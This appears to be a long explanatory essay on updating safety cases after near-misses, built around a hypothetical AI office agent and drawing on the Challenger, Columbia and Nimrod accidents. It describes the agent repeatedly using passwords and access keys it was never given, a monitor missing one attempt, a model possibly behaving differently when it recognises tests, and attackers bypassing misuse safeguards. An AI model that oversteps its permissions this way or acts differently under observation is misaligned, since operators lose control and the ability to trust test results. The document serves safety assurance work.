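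The office agent's original estimate was 0.073 serious harms a year. Suppose the company had allowed a 5% chance that its argument was unsound, and guessed that the agent would cause two serious harms a year in that case. The expected number would have been 0.95 × 0.073 + 0.05 × 2, or 0.17, already over the limit. If the near-miss raises the chance of an unsound argument to 30%, the total becomes 0.65. The two harms a year and the 30% are both guesses, but the original estimate also relied on a guess, because leaving out the second term amounts to setting it at zero.

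### What distorts the data from AI agents

The formulas treat each task or attempt as an independent trial. This is often roughly right for people, who make different mistakes. But every copy of the office agent runs the same model, so whatever leads one copy to borrow a password can lead all of them to do it.

Test data have the same weakness. Suppose the testers produced the 300 staged attempts by writing 30 scenarios and rewording each one ten times. If the monitor always gives the same verdict on all ten versions, the company really has 30 trials, and the bound on the miss rate before deployment was 10%, not 1%. When the verdicts agree only partly, statisticians use an effective number of trials,

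n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of trials, m is the size of each group and ρ (rho) is the correlation within a group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts are worth about 55, and the bound is 5.5%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extend conservative inference to tests that may depend on one another.

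Shared causes also make a quiet record less informative. If a widely used document template sets off a burst of 50 attempts about once a year, a 25-day record has a 93% chance of containing no burst.

The agent may also change during the record. If the model's supplier had updated it after the first 20,000 tasks, and all 12 attempts came later, only the later 30,000 tasks should count, and the bound would be 6.5 attempts in 10,000 instead of 3.9. Discarding everything from before an update seems wasteful, though, when the new version is probably at least as safe. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough to meet the safety claim. If the assessor is certain that a new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million.

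The last figure is more than the original version needed from scratch, because the first assessment relied on strong confidence in the original design, while the second relies on a weaker belief about how the versions compare. If a supplier updates an AI agent every month, a good record with last month's model carries over only as far as someone can show that the new model is no worse, and 80% confidence in that is not nearly enough.

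Claim 2 is more sensitive than the other claim to undetected events, because its evidence consists of the events that are hardest to find. The company searched its logs and found no more missed attempts, but the search could have overlooked some. If it finds only half of them, the one known miss suggests that there were two. The number of attempts would then rise from 12 to 13, which hardly changes the attempt rate, but the share that the monitor missed would rise from 8% to 15%.

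Better detection increases the number of recorded events. Suppose four attempts a month get past the monitor, and the company replaces a log search that finds a quarter of them with one that finds three quarters. The count rises from one a month to three, though the agent has not changed. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, makes the related point that a rise or fall in the number of reports to the US aviation system's voluntary reporting program for pilots is not a reliable sign that flying has become more or less safe.

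Changes in what counts as an event also make trends in risk hard to read. The first nuclear precursor report covered 1969 to 1979 and estimated the rate of severe core damage at 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years. The estimate for 1980 and 1981 was 14 times lower. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, attributes the lower risk of those events partly to better equipment, but the programme later changed its selection rules and models so often that he considers it inappropriate to read overall trends from its reports. An AI operator that kept its old logs has an advantage, because it can search them again and recount past events by the new standard.

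A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. The company cannot tell from the counts whether the office agent's test tasks were easier than live ones or the agent recognised them as tests. If it recognised them, the company could have run 90,000 clean test tasks and reported a bound of 0.33 in 10,000 while the live rate was still 2.4 in 10,000. More trials reduce only the uncertainty about behaviour in tests, and none of the formulas can correct for a difference between test and live behaviour. To detect such a difference, the company would have to put test tasks made from real work into the agent's ordinary queue, with no sign that they are tests, and see whether the attempts reappear.

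## How near-misses get misread

The counts from the office agent leave little doubt that its risk is over the limit. Some people at the company will probably conclude the opposite, because the agent tried to get into an employee's account and no harm followed. Psychologists have reproduced this reaction in experiments, and it contributed to the loss of two space shuttles and a military aircraft.

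### What the experiments found

Much of the evidence comes from Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a fictional manager of an unmanned space mission who had cut corners under time pressure. Every participant read about the same decisions, but in different versions the mission succeeded, failed because of a problem the manager had overlooked, or survived that problem by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly when the mission survived by luck as when it succeeded, and significantly lower when it failed.

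In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley tested how near-misses affect later decisions. Participants controlled a rover on Mars and chose whether to drive on through a likely dust storm or wait. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near-misses. That group chose to drive on more often. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people calculate from the risk they feel, and think the near-misses lowered the felt risk.

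A participant could defend this choice. A near-miss sometimes justifies a lower estimate, as the railway crossing with the emergency exit showed, and somebody who distrusted the failure data might treat the rover's survival as better evidence. This is harder to argue for hurricanes, because a house that escaped one storm by luck is no stronger in the next. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people who read about earlier near-misses were less likely to buy flood insurance, both among the general public and among people with a particular interest in risk and natural disasters. In a second study, about whether to evacuate, the effect persisted when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage.

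How a near-miss is described affects how people respond to it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people made riskier decisions when they read a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur, and took more precautions when they read it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for household evacuations, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. In an article on PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk site, the researchers call near-misses read the first way "resilient" and those read the second way "vulnerable", and note that almost any near-miss can be read either way.

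These were mostly imaginary decisions with little at stake. Airline records suggest that organisations with written procedures do better, but only in some cases. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016), in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines improved after accidents and after near-misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near-misses that gave no clear warning of serious danger.

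The office agent's twelfth attempt was not obviously dramatic either. One manager could report it as "attempted login unsuccessful, no data accessed", and another as "only an expired password kept the agent out of an employee's account". Both reports are accurate, but the first would probably get the agent switched back on sooner. The second is better because it includes what prevented the harm.

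### The Space Shuttle

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The design did not allow for gas to damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They found erosion again after later flights, and the shuttle had returned safely each time.

By 1985 officials were using erosion of the rings that sealed the space shuttle's booster joints as part of their argument for flying. On one flight that January, gas eroded a ring through about a third of its radius. Tests had shown that a ring would still seal with a cut three times as deep, so officials cited a safety factor of three. On 28 January 1986 a booster joint on Challenger failed, and all seven people on board died.

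Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, argued in an appendix to its report that this was a misuse of "safety factor". Engineers build a bridge to carry more than its expected load so that it has a margin for surprises. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed even though the bridge is still standing, and it is wrong to claim a safety factor of three. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion meant that engineers did not understand the joint and had no grounds for expecting the next erosion to stop at a third.

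Officials also misread the record by leaving out the flights on which nothing had happened. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the cold forecast for the morning would stiffen the rings. The discussion compared temperatures only among the flights with damaged rings, and damage had occurred on both warm and cold days. The commission later counted all the flights:

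| Temperature of the joint at launch | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights were among the seven damaged ones would have been about 0.3%. The engineers also needed to count the 17 undamaged flights, all of which were warm.

After years studying the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers mostly followed procedure, though many people had concluded that they knowingly broke the rules. Each time O-ring damage appeared, they acknowledged it, analysed it, formally accepted the risk and flew again. The accepted damage then became the standard for judging the next case. In 1985, after gas burned through one O-ring and reached its backup, NASA imposed a formal restriction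 on launches, then waived it for every flight up to and including Challenger's last. Vaughan calls this process the "normalization of deviance". It is hard to see from inside because each decision is only slightly more permissive than the one before. Comparing the latest damage with the original requirement of no erosion would have exposed it.

NASA repeated the pattern with the foam insulation on the shuttle's external fuel tank. The tank was originally required not to shed debris that could damage the shuttle. The board that investigated the loss of Columbia found that foam came off on more than 80% of the flights with usable images, and that NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights. In October 2002 a large piece from the front of the tank hit one of the boosters. NASA ordered an analysis but kept flying without waiting for it to finish. On Columbia's next launch,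 in January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank broke open the edge of the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its way home, and all seven people on board died.

### The Nimrod

The shuttle's managers had years of small warnings, while the Royal Air Force had a shorter and clearer one before the Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. Engineers checking another Nimrod, XV227, after a flight on 22 November 2004 found that part of a hot-air duct had failed. An inquiry blamed corrosion and recommended new ducts across the fleet as soon as possible, according to a minister's written answer that Da4orce (2007) copied to a pilots' forum thread, *Nimrod Information*. Tappers Dad (2007) posted a list of the damage in the same thread, apparently from the same inquiry. It includes heat damage to the face of the No. 7 fuel tank, and fuel couplings that leaked because their seals were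 damaged.

In 2004, heat from a broken duct on an RAF Nimrod damaged a fuel tank and caused leaks, but by luck nothing ignited. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that the event should have been a "wake up call". The 2006 fire on Nimrod XV230 started in the bay beside the No. 7 tank and was ignited by the same system of ducts, although the duct on XV230 probably had not ruptured. According to the executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the most likely source of the fuel was an overflow during air-to-air refuelling. The investigators of the 2004 event had found why the duct broke, but the event revealed a broader problem, because new ducts would have dealt with the corrosion and still left a very hot pipe where fuel could reach it.

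The safety case should have caught the wider problem, and the duct failed about four months before work on it finished. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the review's dates for that work, April 2001 to March 2005. Yet nobody considered what the failure meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

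According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct. The Ministry of Defence team then rated that hazard "Tolerable".

The 30-year record was weaker evidence than it sounded because much of it came from before the aircraft and their use changed. The manufacturer had added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, the air force had used the fleet much more heavily since the late 1990s, and the aircraft were ageing. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had also caused no alarm. He counts twelve organisational causes that the accident shared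 with the loss of Columbia. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) lists "success-engendered optimism" as one of them.

### Leveson's criticism of safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, sees the Nimrod as an example of a flaw in safety cases themselves. After many people proposed safety cases as the remedy for the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster of 2010, she studied them and argued against them in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Her main objection is confirmation bias. The writers of a safety case start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it, so they tend to overlook other evidence.

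In the 2014 mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson adds that reviewers have the same bias as writers, and that most of the published safety cases she has seen were incorrect. She also doubts that regulators can be expert in every kind of argument a company might devise. Unless somebody finds a way to combat the bias, she prefers fixed rules based on past experience, like those that have given civil aviation one of the best safety records of any industry.

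Peter Wilkinson, a former British offshore regulator who helped design Australia's equivalent, accepts that confirmation bias is a serious problem. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, he says this is why Britain and Australia rely on a strong regulator to challenge each safety case. He rejects Leveson's claim that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases, for which she gave no source, and complains that she relies too heavily on the Nimrod example. He also points out that fixed rules similarly imply that anyone who follows them will be safe. Leveson's preference for fixed rules is also harder to apply to frontier AI, because the field is too new to have decades of accidents on which to base them.

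*Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message on the same mailing list, objects that building an argument for a conclusion becomes confirmation bias only once people act as if the argument were true. The author concedes that everyone does this after a safety case has been accepted. For near-misses, this concession matters more than the rest of the debate, because a near-miss happens after acceptance, when managers have already told customers that the system is safe and staff have built their work around it.

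The layout of the argument may add to the problem. Haddon-Cave warns that Goal Structuring Notation can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the diagram begins with the goal of showing that the system is safe. BlackBerry QNX, a software supplier, cites "some evidence" that the notation leads to confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, dismiss some common objections as based on false premises but consider the objection about confirmation bias credible.

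### Ways to counter the bias

One response is to write down the arguments against safety, which *Assurance 2.0* calls defeaters. This could become a formality. *Defeater Cards* warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which make an argument look more thoroughly tested than it is. The office agent's designers could list ten objections they already knew how to answer and leave out stray passwords. The proposed remedy is to record how much each doubt would weaken the argument if it were correct, which makes a list of trivial doubts easy to spot.

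This approach has some experimental support, though from outside engineering. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave students with strong views on the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder. Students usually find the study that agrees with them more convincing. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did not help, but asking them whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result removed the bias. An investigator could similarly ask whether the company would still consider the monitor's miss on the twelfth attempt a minor matter if the password had worked.

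A second reply is independent review, but the Nimrod's independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, signed off the safety case without reading any of BAE's reports. Britain's current manual for military air safety cases, *MASSC*, leaves the choice of reviewer open, provided that commercial, peer or rank pressure does not unduly influence the reviewer. This condition removes some reasons for approving a bad argument, but it doesn't ensure that the reviewer reads it. *Assurance 2.0* observes that outside reviewers are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. After a near-miss, the operator should probably bring them in before its own staff settle on an explanation.

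All 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) had used some form of independent or peer review, and 12 had used defeaters. Only five described reviewers checking, step by step, whether each claim followed from the ones below it, which they contrasted with reviews of spelling, notation or style. These figures describe what practitioners do and don't measure how many errors either method finds.

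The third reply is to state in advance what would refute each claim. Before deployment, the office agent's company could have written that ten or more attempts in the first 50,000 tasks would refute claim 1. An agent exactly at its limit would make that many attempts only about 3% of the time. Nobody could then have argued that the 12 attempts were about what the company expected.

Medicine provides the best evidence that such commitments change conclusions. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit. Around then, researchers began registering in advance which outcome would decide the result, and only 2 of the 25 later trials (8%) reported a significant benefit. Other changes over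 the same period may explain part of the drop, but its size suggests that researchers who were free to choose the outcome often chose a flattering one.

Leveson and Wilkinson agree that direct evidence about safety cases is much thinner. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's safety case rules improved how companies identify and control hazards. Neither side names a study that measures whether counter-arguments or outside reviewers improve decisions after a near-miss. Both are still worth using on the office agent, since a few days of an outsider's time is a small burden compared with one serious harm.

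### Overreacting to a vivid event

The same research on framing suggests how the opposite error arises. When people picture a near-miss as a disaster that almost happened, they take more precautions, whether or not the underlying weakness is large. In December 2001 a passenger on a flight to Miami tried and failed to set off a bomb in his shoe. From 2006 to 2025, most passengers at US airports had to take off their shoes for screening. The rule may have deterred some attackers, though nobody can count how many, but it dealt with only one hiding place and took up many millions of hours. The larger weakness was in the screening as a whole. In 2015 news organisations reported that undercover government testers had got banned items past the screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

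The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of service in June 2026 may be another example, if Anthropic was right that the bypass was minor.

In the office agent's case, the stolen password stands out. The company might respond by making every employee choose a new password, searching years of documents for old ones and buying new login software. Suppose all this worked perfectly, and only the twelfth attempt had involved a stolen password. The other 11 attempts would remain, a rate of 2.2 in 10,000 tasks, which is still more than twice the limit in claim 1. The company would have spent its budget on one route without examining the agent's tendency to step outside its tasks. Recalculating the risk as if a proposed repair worked perfectly takes little effort and can reveal this problem before the company pays for the repair.

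Overreaction also discourages reporting, since staff who have seen a trivial event shut down their work for a month will be slower to report the next one. Haddon-Cave's advice to be "risk sensible", rather than risk averse or cavalier, is sound but vague. The calculation is more useful because it gives people something specific to disagree about.

### Signs that a reviewer can look for

A reviewer who arrives months after a near-miss can often learn from the documents what people were thinking. The version history is a good place to start because it shows any threshold that somebody changed after the event. Suppose the office agent's company had set its limit at ten attempts and raised it to 15 the week after the twelfth. The change could have an honest reason, such as an arithmetic error in the original limit. A fair test is whether the reason would have been just as good before the event,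 and "None of the 12 attempts did any harm" fails that test. A reviewer can also look for repeated waivers like NASA's, which left the restriction in place on paper but with no effect.

Reviewers should search the safety argument for the phrase "no harm occurred." It belongs in the description of an event, but sometimes reappears later as evidence that the system is safe. The reviewer should then ask which of the safeguards the argument relies on prevented the harm. If an expired password or a spam filter prevented it instead, the phrase is not evidence that the system is safe.

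Investigators may also describe the cause as a one-off. A detailed enough description can make any event look unique, so the reviewer should read a year's worth of "isolated" events together and look for what they share. Human Factors 101 notes that fuel leaks on Harrier and Tornado jets were relevant to the Nimrod, which had similar design features, but nobody made the connection. At the office agent's company, a borrowed password in March and a borrowed access key in June might be reported separately and attributed to different causes, though in both cases the agent used credentials that nobody had given it.

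The last sign is a top claim that stays the same after every event. This can be legitimate, because a good argument can tolerate some failures, but the numbers and claims beneath it should have changed, and the margin should usually have shrunk. If the estimate in the office agent's safety case is still 0.073 serious harms per year after 12 attempts and a miss, the reviewer should ask what new evidence offset them.

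## Revising the safety case and keeping it current

The office agent's safety case still gives a figure of 0.073 serious harms a year, which the live data no longer support. The company can repair the argument in several ways, but some would improve the document without making the agent safer. The company also needs a way to notice when the repaired argument stops being true.

### What the company can change

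In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, Kelly and McDermid divide the work into two phases. In the damage phase, engineers trace what a challenge has undermined, and in the recovery phase they repair it. Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether a weaker claim, a narrower permitted use or more evidence would restore the argument. The company can also change the system, add a safeguard to the argument, or withdraw the case.

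Changing the system makes sense when the investigation has found a cause that the company can remove. But the existing evidence was gathered on the old system. If the company retrains the monitor to recognise borrowed passwords, the 300 staged attempts that the previous version stopped are weaker evidence of safety, because the new version may have become worse at something else. Kelly and McDermid therefore treat every repair as a new challenge to the safety argument and trace its effects through the rest of the argument. They also recommend recording why engineers decided that a change left a claim unaffected, so that later reviewers can check those decisions.

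Narrowing the permitted use works if the trouble came from a use that the company can do without and can reliably block. Suppose filing made up 30,000 of the 50,000 live tasks and produced only two of the 12 attempts. Restricting the agent to filing would still leave claim 1 unsupported, because two events in 30,000 tasks give a 95% upper bound of 2.1 in 10,000, twice the claim's limit. The smaller workload helps, but with the pooled figure for the monitor, the estimate only falls from 0.43 serious harms a year to 0.14, which is still over the limit of 0.1. The company also chose filing because it had few attempts, and with enough categories of task, one will have few by chance. It would need new data on filing before relying on even the 0.14.

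Weakening a claim is reasonable if the company can strengthen another part of the argument to compensate. For example, it could raise the limit in claim 1 to 4 attempts in 10,000 tasks, just above the bound from the live data. That would allow 292 attempts a year, of which the monitor could miss only about 1 in 290. To show that the monitor is this reliable, the company would need roughly 880 representative staged attempts without a miss. Raising the limit in the top claim from 0.1 to 0.5 serious harms a year would be much easier, but it would mean accepting more harm. Whoever set the original limit should make that decision, not the engineers who need the case to pass.

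New evidence is the right repair when the doubt concerns the old evidence and nothing suggests that the claim is false. Kelly and McDermid describe a reactor protection system that must respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code put the slowest response at 2.7 seconds, and tests measured 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool. The tests still support the claim, so the engineers could accept a weaker argument for a while, but Kelly and McDermid think that rerunning the analysis on a corrected tool is probably best. If the new answer were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would restate that sub-claim and leave the claims above it unchanged. Kelly and McDermid compare this kind of margin to a car's crumple zone. The office agent never had much margin, and its live data contradict claim 1, so better tests alone cannot repair that claim.

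Withdrawing the safety case is appropriate when no combination of repairs supports the top claim, or when the event shows that the company's method of finding hazards missed a whole type of hazard. The agent then stays off until somebody can write a different argument.

### Telling a real repair from an empty one

Safety cases have a reputation for being easy to patch. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) lists assurance added after the fact as a known weakness of current practice, and thinks a better process would help more than new notations or tools. After a near-miss, a simple check is to require the revised case to rule out some future observation that the old one allowed.

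Suppose the company rewrites claim 2 as "the monitor stops 99% of the attempts it is designed to recognise". The twelfth attempt would no longer contradict the claim, but neither would any future miss, because the company could always reply that the monitor was not designed to recognise that attempt. Suppose the company instead adds a claim that the retrained monitor will stop at least 95% of attempts involving borrowed credentials. The old case set no separate limit for these attempts, whereas a run of misses on them would refute the new claim.

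A company can pass the check with a prediction that nobody expects to fail, such as "the agent will make fewer than 1,000 attempts a day". The prediction should instead rule out something that would probably happen if the doubt were justified. Weakening a claim fails the check by itself because the weaker claim rules out less than before, so the company also needs to make a stronger claim elsewhere. Some corrections do not need to pass. The reactor engineers who rerun a faulty analysis have improved their case even if it rules out nothing new.

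### Whether expired passwords now count

The company has so far treated the expired password as luck. Someone will probably propose adding "password expiry limits the damage from missed attempts" to the safety case. That sentence is true, but it fails the check because it is compatible with almost any future event.

To do better, the company needs to state a numerical limit. Suppose it searches every document the agent can read and finds 200 passwords, 16 of which (8%) still work. It could then claim that at most 10% of the passwords the agent can reach will work in any monthly search. This is a real repair because a search that found 15% would refute the claim.

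The 8% chance of getting in despite password expiry applies to a single try with a password picked at random. An agent that tried ten would get in about 57% of the time if each had an 8% chance, and an agent that preferred recent documents would probably do better. Expiry also does nothing to stop attempts that involve no password, which were 11 of the 12. Assuming that 8% of borrowed-password attempts succeed despite expiry, the estimate falls from 0.43 serious harms a year to 0.40 if the monitor misses all kinds of attempt equally often, or to about 0.03 if it misses only attempts with borrowed passwords. One known miss is not enough to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

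The company could more easily delete the 16 working passwords. It decides to do that, retrain the monitor, and rewrite the agent's instructions to specify which accounts and files each type of task may involve. It leaves expiry out of the safety argument. It still has to test whether these changes work.

### Indicators tied to claims

Engineers who work on driverless cars have a fairly developed method for noticing when a safety claim is no longer true. UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measured quantity tied to one claim, with a threshold beyond which the claim counts as violated. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, the main author of the standard's first draft, treats a violation as a defect in the safety case even if no one was hurt.

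*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that UL 4600 distinguishes between lagging and leading indicators. Lagging indicators count things that have already gone wrong, such as crashes, while leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a backup system, are meant to give warning before a serious loss. Under UL 4600, developers may not rely on lagging indicators alone. They must also record which version of the system each measurement came from, which matters for an AI agent whose supplier may replace the model every few months.

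Denney and Pai (2024) point out in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* that an indicator also needs an exposure, the amount of use over which events are counted. For example, "no more than ten attempts" means little without "in 50,000 tasks". The office agent's indicators could look like this.

| Claim | What the company measures | Exposure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Attempts | Confirmed out-of-scope attempts, including any found in later log searches | 50,000 live tasks | 10 or more |
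| 2. Misses | Harmless staged attempts, mixed into the live queue, that the monitor misses | 100 staged attempts | 4 or more |
| 3. Harm | Systems where the agent could do serious harm, using its own permissions or credentials it can read | One daily scan | Any system that the experts have not reviewed |
| Top claim | Serious harms | One year | 1 for a review, 2 to count as violated |

A monitor that missed exactly 1% of attempts would fail the second indicator about 2% of the time, and one that missed 5% would fail it 74% of the time. The company cannot measure claim 3 directly, because there are too few missed attempts to show what fraction does harm. The scan instead checks the assumption behind the experts' judgement that they knew everything the agent could reach. It would have found the passwords in old documents before the agent did. The last indicator responds only after harm has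 occurred, and it gathers evidence slowly. An agent exactly at its limit has about a 10% chance of causing a serious harm in a given year, so one harm is weak evidence that the agent exceeds the limit, but the chance of two or more is about 0.5%.

Good readings on all four would not prove that the agent is safe. Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can be false while its indicator looks fine, and that a large safety case has more claims than anyone can measure. They propose extra monitors to check the indicators. If a serious harm occurred while the indicators for claims 1 to 3 were within their thresholds, the company would know that its set of indicators had a gap. Ratiu and colleagues also doubt that a leading indicator will always leave enough time to respond. For cars, the responses range from lowering the speed to grounding the whole fleet, and a larger fleet leaves less time because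 it accumulates exposure faster.

### Dynamic safety cases

Indicators achieve little unless somebody has to act on them. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed a way to build the reaction into the safety case in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), using an example from aviation. Habli, in *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, describes four activities that repeat for as long as the system is in use:

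1. **Identify** the sources of doubt in the argument and link each to something measurable. For the office agent, the doubt that test tasks resemble real work links to the difference between the two attempt rates.
2. **Monitor** those quantities while the system runs.
3. **Analyse** whether any has crossed its threshold, and update the confidence in the claims that depend on it.
4. **Respond** by changing the system, the argument or both, according to rules agreed in advance.

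Habli gives two examples of such rules. In the first, software removes a branch of the argument when an assumption about traffic density turns out to be false. In the second, it creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence when confidence in a claim drops below a set level. The second seems more suitable for near-misses, because deciding what should replace a branch is harder to automate than removing it.

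Denney and Pai's 2024 version also calculates how much the risk has changed. Their example, which uses invented numbers, is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera. A safeguard is supposed to switch off the camera system when it goes wrong. The safeguard failed in eight of 32 flight tests, so it is 75% reliable. The indicator allows two failures in ten runs. Then the operators delay the switch-off so that aircraft clear the runway sooner, and the safeguard fails four times in ten. The estimated chance of the aircraft leaving the side of the runway rises by 49%, from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. When the operators also delay the emergency brakes, the estimate reaches 24 in 100,000, which is over the limit.

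All of this might happen without an accident. Denney and Pai call it practical drift, and it resembles what happened with the space shuttle's O-rings. They insist that the operator keep counting failures against the original requirement even after relaxing the safeguard, because otherwise those failures would disappear from the record.

A simpler updating rule comes from Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*. It treats a limit as if it were past data, so the office agent's claim 1 becomes three attempts in 30,000 tasks. Over the next 50,000 tasks the limit allows five attempts. If the agent makes five or fewer, the number stays. The agent made 12, so the new rate is

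(3 + 12) / (30,000 + 50,000) = 1.9 in 10,000

The same step for the monitor gives (3 + 1) / (300 + 12), or 1.3%, and the estimate becomes 0.18 serious harms a year. This is over the limit, so the rule is to stop operating, reassess the risk and redesign. The estimate is lower than the 0.43 calculated earlier, mainly because this method counts the 30,000 easy test tasks as equal to live ones and does not calculate a new 95% bound. Both calculations lead to the same decision here, but they might not have if the excess over the limit had been smaller.

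*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) proposes giving violations more weight than clean periods. The method divides the opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r successes and s failures, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and the rest is uncertainty. A clean period increases belief slowly, while a violation adds to the counts and also moves some belief directly to disbelief.

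For the office agent's monitor, 11 successes and one miss give 7% disbelief. Adding those 12 results to the 300 staged attempts would leave belief at 99%. If the penalty then moves 7% of that belief, belief falls to 92%, a drop somebody is more likely to notice. The penalty is a deliberate choice and does not follow from probability theory. The belief figure is closer to a success rate than to the chance that a claim such as "at most 1%" is true, so the company would need to choose its alarm level carefully.

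Herd and Heinemann tested the method only in a driving simulator, on software that detects traffic cones. Every cone's position in the simulator is known, so they could count the missed ones exactly. The office agent's company has to search for misses and may not find them all. The method also assumes that successive periods are independent, which is doubtful for an agent that repeats its mistakes.

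*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Carmen Cârlan and colleagues, December 2024) is the main proposal for frontier AI. It combines safety performance indicators with arguments that software can check for consistency with the current state of the system. When an indicator crosses its threshold or the system changes, the software identifies the affected claims and people revise them. The paper demonstrates the method on a template for a safety case about cyberattacks, showing that one can attach indicators to such an argument and trace a change through it. The demonstration does not test whether the indicators would give warning in time, how many false alarms they would raise, or whether a company under pressure would act on them. Answering those questions would require a deployed system and a record of near-misses.

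### A running estimate of misuse risk

Many safety cases for frontier models concern people misusing the model, rather than a model misbehaving by itself as the office agent does. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could keep estimating the risk of misuse after release. The central quantity is the time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards.

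The developer pays a red team to try to obtain answers to a set of harmful requests, and records how long each success takes. If the safeguards would have banned an account, the developer adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new one. A model then turns these times into risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the AI system. Safeguards work by making attackers spend longer to reach the same chance of success.

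Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can use two a day, so the attack takes 30 days without safeguards and 75 days with safeguards that add 45. If 40% of attackers would persist for 30 days but only 10% for 75, the safeguards stop three quarters of the attackers who would otherwise have got all 60 answers. Then somebody posts a bypass that cuts the added time to five days. Nobody has used it to cause harm, so the event is a near-miss, but most of the protection is gone, and the model immediately shows the increase in risk.

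Under Clymer and colleagues' approach, the developer's red team keeps working throughout deployment, searching the internet and black markets for bypasses as real attackers would. If risk is forecast to pass the limit, the developer must improve the safeguards within a month or, in an extreme case, restrict access within that time. To check that a month is short enough, they simulated a deployment in which all safeguards suddenly stop working. With their example numbers, risk took three months to pass the limit, because attackers still needed time to finish their attacks.

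Clymer and colleagues note that the month is arbitrary. A month suits harms that take an attacker weeks of work and many requests, but it is far too long if a bypass lets someone do serious damage in an afternoon, and they leave that problem open. They also call the risk estimate a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Very cautious inputs would cause false alarms.

The claim that the developer will correct problems within a month deserves more suspicion, because the evidence for it is the developer's own written procedure. OpenAI presumably had procedures in late May 2026, when its staff noticed agents reaching the internet, but its formal response didn't begin until July. Clymer and colleagues suggest practising the response before release. Response times from those drills, and from each real near-miss, would be better evidence than the procedure.

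### Who has a duty to update

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI sets the clearest duty. Its text, in *AI Act Documents*, requires companies that sign it to write a Model Report before selling a model that could pose what EU law calls systemic risks. Much like a safety case, the report must explain why those risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

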